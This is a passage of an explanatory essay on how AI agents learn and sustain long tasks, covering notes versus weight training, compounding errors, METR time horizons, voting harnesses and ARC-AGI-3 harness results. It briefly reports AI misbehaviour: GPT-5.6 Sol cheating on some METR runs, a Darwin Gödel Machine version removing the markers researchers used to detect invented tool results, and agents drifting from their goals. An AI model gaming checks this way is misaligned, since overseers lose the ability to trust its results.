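Notes have practical advantages that would matter even if training a model while it is in use worked perfectly. They are easy to inspect and copy, and a better model can reuse them. If an entry is out of date, or the law requires its removal, someone can delete it. Nobody knows how to reliably delete a fact spread across billions of weights. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after its release. An agent that writes notes also changes after testing, but an inspector can read the notes.

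The advantage of learning in the weights is that the model doesn't need to look anything up. An agent with notes has to realise that a note might be relevant, find it and apply it correctly, and the agent can fail at each step. Lookups also take time. Khan and Lipizzi gave agents a fixed time allowance for memory and varied the speed of the store. With the fastest store, the agents repeated none of their 12 actions. When each lookup took an extra 110 milliseconds, they didn't have time for any and repeated 7.2 actions on average. The allowance was artificially strict, since a model call takes about a second anyway, but experts make thousands of small judgements that nobody would stop to look up.

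The programmer who senses that a change is wrong is relying on such judgements. Notes could give an agent the facts she knows and many of her procedures. No experiment here shows notes giving a model a new way of seeing a problem, and in the disease studies the model needed one and didn't get it. But no experiment shows that updating a large model's weights while it works would have done better.

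Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, argue for combining external memory with learning in the weights. They base this on the brain, where the hippocampus stores new events quickly and the cortex slowly absorbs what they have in common. Their agent saves experiences in an external memory as it works and can use them immediately. Whenever it has gathered enough, it reviews them and trains its own weights on what seems generally useful.

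For the billing software, facts that may change next month, such as tax rates and customers' preferences, would stay in notes. The developer could train the model on hundreds of past repairs so that it gets better at spotting a faulty change without searching for a similar case. The developer would test the new weights on old tasks before using them, and go back to the previous version if the new one did worse.

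Dorovatas and colleagues have proposed this as a research plan but not yet built it. It would face a problem that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in condensing experience into text, because training on experience also condenses it. A model that draws the wrong lesson from its records could put that lesson into its weights, where it would be much harder to find. Developers would have to keep the original records so that they could retrain the model from them.

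## Whether errors accumulate over long runs

A long job gives an agent many chances to go wrong, however it learns. Yann LeCun considers this a fatal weakness of language models. LeCun (2024) argued on a slide for a talk at Harvard that if each token has a probability e of taking the reply outside the set of correct answers, a reply of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

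The same formula applies to an agent's steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing repairs a mistake, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Steps at which the chance falls to about half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

The last column also supports a more hopeful reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is ln s / ln p. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the possible run about ten times as long, even though it adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps.

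The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that no error is repaired. The second assumption is false for most agents. A coding agent that breaks to_local() can run the test, see it fail and try again. If it makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the halfway point moves from 69 steps to 693. The errors that matter are then the ones its checks miss. On one set of Python exercises, for example, many of the faulty programs that Reflexion's agent wrote passed the agent's own tests.

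*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that assuming errors are independent is a strong assumption. But he kept his conclusion, and the trade publication PPC Land reported him still calling autoregressive models "doomed" in September 2025. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and treats the rest as an empirical question of whether a model with recoverable errors fits real systems better.

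### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times shorter than the human time.

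| Model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or more than 270 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and growth since then has been faster. If errors compounded at a constant rate, an increase in the horizon from one hour to 12 would mean that agents now fail about a twelfth as often per minute of human work.

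The recent figures are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ in whether runs in which it cheated are counted as failures, left out or counted as successes. METR considers none of them robust.

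Reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried different ways of treating the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

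METR's November 2026 update to its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the post's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

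A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to dependable work. In the original paper, the horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple rule fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. The rule is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, so its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

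S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord thought its fit to the data suggested that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The rule also predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that gives 19 minutes at 80%, close to METR's estimate of 15, and less than one minute at 99%.

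People did better than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. From that, the rule predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better at correcting mistakes. Ord also noted that the human data combine results from people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), which lets the risk of failure change over time. The risk is constant when κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

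He may have given it up too soon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from these curves whether the risk falls during a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 90% chance in each hour of a hard one, and the two kinds are equally common. It completes half of the one-hour tasks. If the risk were constant and the same for every task, it would complete 25% of the two-hour tasks. Instead it completes 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. The risk appears to fall with time, although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that the curves METR and Hamilton fitted can arise even if the risk rises during each task.

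Tasks seem to differ a lot in how likely an agent is to complete them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every run had been an independent coin toss, six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Many failures on long tasks that look like accumulated bad luck therefore happen because the model can't do the task at all. Retrying helps only when the agent can sometimes complete the task.

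The estimates are most uncertain for tasks that need high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the type of curve METR uses predicts, and the data can't show which is right.

### Mistakes left in the context

Seeing what happens within a run requires checking individual steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired many common five-letter words with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" was 12 and "chair" was −30, the total after both was −18. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

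Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 15 turns. Its accuracy on each new addition, meaning whether the addition was right given the previous total, also fell as the run went on.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. A likely cause is that training teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before. Models with more than 200 billion weights stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. So errors aren't independent, and the pⁿ formula is too optimistic for these models.

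Letting the models reason before answering removed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models trained to do this were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also allowed much longer runs within a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. For models that didn't reason first, removing old turns from the prompt reduced self-conditioning more than asking them to check their own answers did.

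An agent's harness can apply the second remedy by starting a fresh context, but the agent's notes may carry the mistakes into it. A wrong total is harder to spot in a summary than in a transcript, because the summary leaves out the steps that led to it.

Reasoning models can still lose accuracy when tasks get longer. Zhao asked two open reasoning models to carry out a series of steps, then asked for twice as many. In all four experiments, the longer request lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk of failure rises during long runs, and that performance can collapse within 16 steps when agents direct themselves. It recommends planning for shorter runs than a constant error rate would allow.

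### A million moves by vote

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that an unreliable model can complete a very long task with the right harness. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When asked for the whole solution at once, leading models of the time began to fail beyond five or six disks.

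The researchers' system, MAKER, makes fresh calls to the model for every move. Each prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. No prompt includes the earlier history, so self-conditioning can't occur. One wrong move would still spoil the run, so MAKER repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other.

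The chance that the right answer wins follows from a short argument. Assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree, and let each vote be right with probability p. Any series of votes that the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a series that the wrong answer wins, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the first. Every winning series pairs with a losing one in this way, so the total chance of losing is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the total chance of winning. The two add up to 1, which gives:

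P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. The table uses p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a four-vote lead takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, because the model is nearly always right. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

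In the actual run, the small model GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand. With a required lead of three votes for each move, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The formula assumes that the votes are independent, but on a few moves the model tended to repeat the same mistake, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, on the theory that the model has become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and discarding long or misformatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting doesn't help on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of the right answer to 16%.

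MAKER needs a task that someone already knows how to split into small steps, and each step's prompt has to contain all the information needed for that step. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for the puzzle, which a few lines of ordinary code could have solved. They say they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a very long procedure, not to produce the solution. In an early extension, models also propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals, and the researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers.

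Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare. A program can easily check whether two disk moves match, but two good repairs of to_local() might not share a line of code, so it can't simply count them as votes for one answer. An agent would learn more by running the tests on each repair. Small steps matter too. If each call made 100 moves with 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of calls would get every move right, and the computation needed for voting rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. This may be why voting barely helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, where a single reply covered many additions.

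### Drift from the goal

An agent can also carry out every step correctly while moving away from what the user asked for. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that agents could drift from their goal over long contexts when pressured to. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a simulated hedge fund with the goal of maximising profits. The models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent whose transcript showed drift, they often continued in the same direction.

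This resembles self-conditioning, and it is a problem for the plan in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, where each new model inherits the memories of the last. A stronger model could inherit both the old model's knowledge of the job and its departures from its instructions.

Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off over long conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. The paper models this as a balance between forces that increase drift and forces that reduce it. For example, if every turn added one unit of drift and removed a fifth of what was already there, drift would settle at five units. In LeCun's formula, errors are never corrected, so the chance of being on track can only fall.

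Reminders also work well with a fresh context if the harness includes the user's original request, word for word, in every prompt. A summary of the goal written by the model is less safe because it may already have drifted from that request.

### Repeating a plan that failed

Agents can also get stuck repeating an action, as the model in ReAct did. Newer models do this less. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model, and found that the later model adapted much better after a mistake.

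An external memory can bring the problem back by returning a failed plan after the transcript of the failure is gone. Suppose the billing agent once restarted the server just before a date test happened to pass, and saved the note "To fix a wrong invoice date, restart the server". The next time a date is wrong, that note is the closest match, so the agent restarts the server again. Unless it adds to the note that the restart failed, the same search will return the same note in the next session. Scoring rules that favour recently or frequently used items, like those of the simulated village and ACT-R, make this worse, because using a note raises its score whether or not it helped.

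The obvious remedy is to store results with the advice, as ACE does with its counters, or to use them to guide retrieval, as MemRL does. A harness can also stop an attempt that keeps repeating itself, as Reflexion's did. The evidence that these methods reduce repetition is mostly indirect, because the experiments measured the performance of whole memory systems. The clearest case is the agent in WebShop that did better after its page-clicking routine was deleted. Someone first had to work out which routine was causing the problem, and an agent that trusts its memory may not check it for the cause.

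## Whether the ability lies in the model or in the harness

MAKER made a million moves without an error, but its designers had written the strategy and the model only carried it out. With most agents, it is harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. One way to do so is to keep the model fixed, change the harness and measure how much the score changes. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test from ARC Prize, has produced unusually good data for this comparison because many people have run the same few models on it in different harnesses.

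### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The first level of each game is easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two out of ten members of the public finished it on their first attempt.

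The score for a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. If people needed 20 actions and the agent took 40, it got 25%. If it took 100, it got 4%, and at that point ARC Prize stops the attempt. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them. Later levels carry more weight.

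A score of 100% is well above most people's scores, because h is based only on people who finished the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Anyone can play those 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" ones and keeps another 55 for its competition. Public scores are weaker evidence because a harness's designers may have studied the games, and ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in its April paper, but its testing policy now describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better. Comparing a public score with a semi-private score therefore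 can't show what a harness contributed, even if the model is the same.

### One harness, newer models

ARC Prize's own harness, now called the Standard harness, does very little. At launch, the model was told in its prompt that it was playing a game, that the goal was to win and that its whole reply would be carried to the next turn. The model couldn't run code or save files. The table gives semi-private scores in this harness. The last two scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

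| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% |

Small differences between companies' scores may not mean much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. But a difference in interface is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.5% to 81%, most of which must come from the models.

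How the models got better is less clear. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted training as a plausible factor. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests. Its evidence was that Gemini 3, given a grid of plain integers, correctly named the colours that the test assigns to them, though the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. A developer can have a model invent thousands of puzzles like those in a test, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes, until few kinds of puzzle are new to it. So human effort aimed at a test can go into a model's weights as easily as into its harness.

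### One model, different harnesses

When OpenAI's researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, they noticed that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a list of moves with brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 40 screens at most, since each screen has 4,096 cells. As a result, the model was working out the game afresh on each turn and also lost the record of its early experiments.

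The researchers turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other compacted old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI didn't report a score for each setting separately, and it has an interest in the result. But ARC Prize accepted the point and began reporting a second score from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses each company's own way of managing context.

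GPT-6 Astra's semi-private scores show how much this matters at every reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. With reasoning switched off, Astra did far better in the adapter than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. That row also complicates OpenAI's explanation. A model with reasoning off should have little private reasoning to retain, yet the gap was still 61 points, so how the visible history is handled probably matters a great deal too. In the Standard harness, "none" beat "low", perhaps because a model that can't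 reason privately reasons in its reply, which the harness keeps.

The adapter runs were also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, compared with about $475 a game for the best Standard run. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

NVIDIA reported a larger change with AVO, a general coding agent that had earlier spent seven days speeding up code for graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of its earlier attempts, results and reasoning, and a supervisor watches for repetition and redirects the agent when it is stuck. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions, scoring 100%. NVIDIA's announcement says that AVO lifted the model from 30%, though it warns further down that the two numbers don't measure AVO's contribution. The 30% is a verified score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*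 (2026), and ARC Prize verifies models on the semi-private games. NVIDIA's run also used a different reasoning setting.

A fairer comparison is with VISTA, a harness that ran Opus 5 through ordinary Claude Code and completed the same 183 levels in 7,542 actions. AVO borrowed parts of its game interface from VISTA but had its own memory and supervisor, and it needed about 12% fewer actions. The memory and supervisor may not account for all of that difference, because AVO also gave the model each screen as text, while VISTA mainly used images.

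The best example of a large gain with the same model on the same games is Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues present in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model describe the screen as objects and variables, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and plan its moves inside that program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema and 13.3% with the official harness. The 95.4% figure is self-reported and somewhat generous, because the researchers used more reasoning to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

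| Model | Games | Less support | More support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% (official) | 38.3% (reasoning retained, history compacted) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% (official) | 95.4% (Schema) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% (Standard) | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% (Standard) | 97.5% (Provider Adapter) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Different sets | 30.2% (official, semi-private) | 100% (AVO, public) |

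### Where the gains came from

ARC Prize originally thought that a good harness mostly contains its designers' intelligence. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One of them, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The TR87 result showed that the model could read the screen. ARC Prize concluded from the BP35 result that success with an engineered harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

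Two of ARC Prize's own entries on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* support the same conclusion. In April 2026, a harness that ARC Prize had deliberately built with as much human intelligence as possible scored 95.3% on the public games. In May, ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, a harness with a memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2%. The leaderboard doesn't name the models, so the comparison is loose, but memory and code execution were clearly not enough for a high score that spring.

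This explanation doesn't work for the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about games. It gives the model back what it had already seen and thought. A person playing under the Standard harness would forget every thought after each move, apart from whatever she had written down. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratchpad, but they did remember what they had been thinking, so the adapter is arguably closer to their conditions. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made roughly the same distinction when he replied to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, and allowed general settings that every customer can use.

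ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should succeed with the Standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. That ability is reasonable to test, and models have improved at it quickly. But a low score reflects poor note-taking as much as poor learning. OpenAI trained its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness also takes away something they have learned to rely on.

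If the adapter mainly removes a handicap, more elaborate harnesses should add little once an agent can see its own history. A comparison METR made on software tasks in early 2026 is consistent with this. Using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, METR tested its own plain harnesses against Claude Code and Codex, and the commercial products did not give significantly longer time horizons.

The newest models can also build some of what designers used to supply. ARC Prize ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote maze_solver.py, then added a program for combat, another to predict the patrols, and a third to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Nobody had asked for those particular tools. Even without code, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for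 the player's position, load and direction.

Astra's 99.9% is therefore hard to credit to a clever harness. ARC Prize doesn't enable code execution unless it says so, and it describes the adapter only as keeping the reasoning and compacting the history, though a company could run its own tools behind the interface, where ARC Prize can't see them. GPT-5.6 Sol, run at up to maximum effort, needed Schema's instructions to write the rules as a program and test them. Two months later Astra did better without such instructions, on games nobody outside ARC Prize had studied. In adapter runs at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

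Weaker models still depend on the people who design their harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, at 2.8%. Yet Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, got 75.6 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few moves at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Its weights don't change during a game, though one of the selected entries uses weights further trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single one. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.6%. ARC Prize (2026) describes its entry at the halfway stage, which also used a small open model and had it play by writing and running Python.

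### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" predicts that harnesses like Schema will not matter for long. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a task into their programs. This helps at first but later holds progress back, and a general method that uses more computing power for search or learning eventually overtakes these programs. His examples include chess, where programs full of human strategy lost to programs that searched more positions, and the speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, in which HARPY did better than Hearsay-II.

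This seems to have happened again, faster, in the summer of 2026. Schema's method of writing and testing a program was a good human insight about how to learn a game, and it added 80 points in July. By September the best model didn't need it. ARC Prize expects the same to happen to any harness idea that is general enough. Its example is written step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting language models and which OpenAI later trained into its o1 model.

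But Sutton's argument is about built-in knowledge, and a loop and an empty store contain none. Astra lost a third of its score when the harness stopped managing its history. More training may reduce that loss without removing the need to keep the history somewhere. Sutton also does not support the first view. He has said that language models may turn out to be another example of his lesson, because they learn from what people wrote rather than from their own experience.

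A different reply is to let a computer search for the harness. In ADAS, which Hu, Lu and Clune published in 2024, a language model writes new agents as programs, tests them and adds them to an archive that it consults when writing the next ones. The best agents it found beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 on a mathematics test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, goes further, because the agent that improves at programming also rewrites its own harness. The system picks an agent from its archive, has it produce a modified version of itself, and keeps that version if it still works, even when it scores lower, because weak versions sometimes lead to strong ones. With the model's weights fixed, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. The changes it made included adding finer tools for editing files and generating several repairs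 to choose between.

Both systems depend on a test to distinguish better harnesses from worse ones, and a search can exploit weaknesses in that test. When researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't run, one version removed the markers the researchers used to detect this.

On ARC-AGI-3, automatically designed harnesses have so far scored lower than those designed by people. Continual Harness, which has a model rewrite its instructions, memory, skills and helper agents after studying its own games, reported 20.5% on the public set in June 2026. A system called a-evolve, whose skills came from competition logs, reported 12.3% in April. TELL, a single agent that writes confirmed facts in one memory file, reported 43.9% on the same day as a-evolve. These scores are also self-reported, with models the leaderboard doesn't name, so they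 don't show which approach is better. They do suggest that automatic design doesn't guarantee a good harness.

When automatic design does work, it also shifts credit from the harness to the model. If a model writes a harness that raises its own score, the ability to write that harness was already in the model, but the model needed a loop, a store and a reliable test to use that ability.

### Is the notebook part of the thinker?

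One might object that an agent that relies on a store doesn't really know what is in it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered the human version of this objection in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything important in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. They say that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

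Clark and Chalmers count the entries in Otto's notebook among his beliefs because the notebook is always at hand, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it without checking, and he put the entries there because he had once accepted them. They didn't mean that everyone knows whatever is in the library.

By those standards, Astra's retained reasoning has a strong claim to be part of the thinker, since the model produced it and the harness restores it automatically. The notes in the Standard harness qualify too. A large searchable store meets the standards less well, because the agents that Khan and Lipizzi tested had all the facts they needed in theirs but mostly didn't search for them. The hand-built harness that scored 95.3% fails the last condition because people at ARC Prize supplied its contents.

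Agno, a company that makes software for agents, has reported a case in between. A small Gemini model scored 37.3 on the public games by itself and 96.4 when it started with notes written by agents using a stronger model. Those agents had already done much of the learning.

Critics of Clark and Chalmers, notably Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reply that a thing can constantly affect thinking without being part of it. They also point out that human memory works differently from a notebook: for example, memories fade and interfere with one another. An agent's notes and weights also differ in what they can do, as the experiments on learning from notes showed, but researchers can measure that difference without deciding where the mind ends.

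The boundary between model and harness matters little to the question of general intelligence. If a model with a loop and a store could learn any job a person can, it would meet ARC Prize's definition in every way that matters to an employer, regardless of whether the store counted as part of the model. The more important question is whether people have to rebuild the harness for each new job. Opus 4.6 in the Duke harness could master one game and not another, and to make that agent general, people would have had to keep adding strategies for every kind of game. Astra's adapter stayed the same across all 55 semi-private games, so the model must have adapted to each game itself, using a record of its own play.

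The boundary also affects how people read test results. Anyone who judged GPT-5.6 Sol in July by its official score of 13.3% on the public games would have been badly wrong about what the same weights could do in Schema, which was available that month. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release faces the same problem, because customers will choose the harness.

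## How results on closed tasks carry over to open-ended work

A closed task has fixed rules, a clear goal and a quick way to check success. ARC-AGI-3 games are closed because, although players aren't told the rules, the rules never change and players can see when they have completed a level. Proving a given theorem is also a closed task, however hard it is. Work is open-ended when part of the job is deciding what to aim for and nobody can tell quickly whether a step has helped, as in running a research project or choosing what a shop should sell.

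An agent loop does best on closed tasks because each cycle ends with a reliable check. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If it can recognise a correct solution, its chance of finding one within 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If it has no way to choose between its 500 answers, its chance of picking a correct one is still 1%. With a check that accepts every correct answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is only about 9%, or 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1).

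A failed check can also show the agent what to change, as the invoice test did by printing both dates. Developers can use the checks to train a model by rewarding the attempts that pass.

### A proof by a team of agents

In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof, found by a team of agents, of a prediction that the mathematicians Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but numbers in some larger systems can split in several. If √−5 is included, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group of a number system measures how far the system is from having unique factorization. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that, across all the systems made by adding the square root of a negative whole number, the average number of elements x of this group that satisfy 5x = 0 is exactly 2. Zero always satisfies the equation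 and the number of solutions is always a power of 5, so the average would be 2 if, for example, a quarter of the systems had five solutions and the rest had one.

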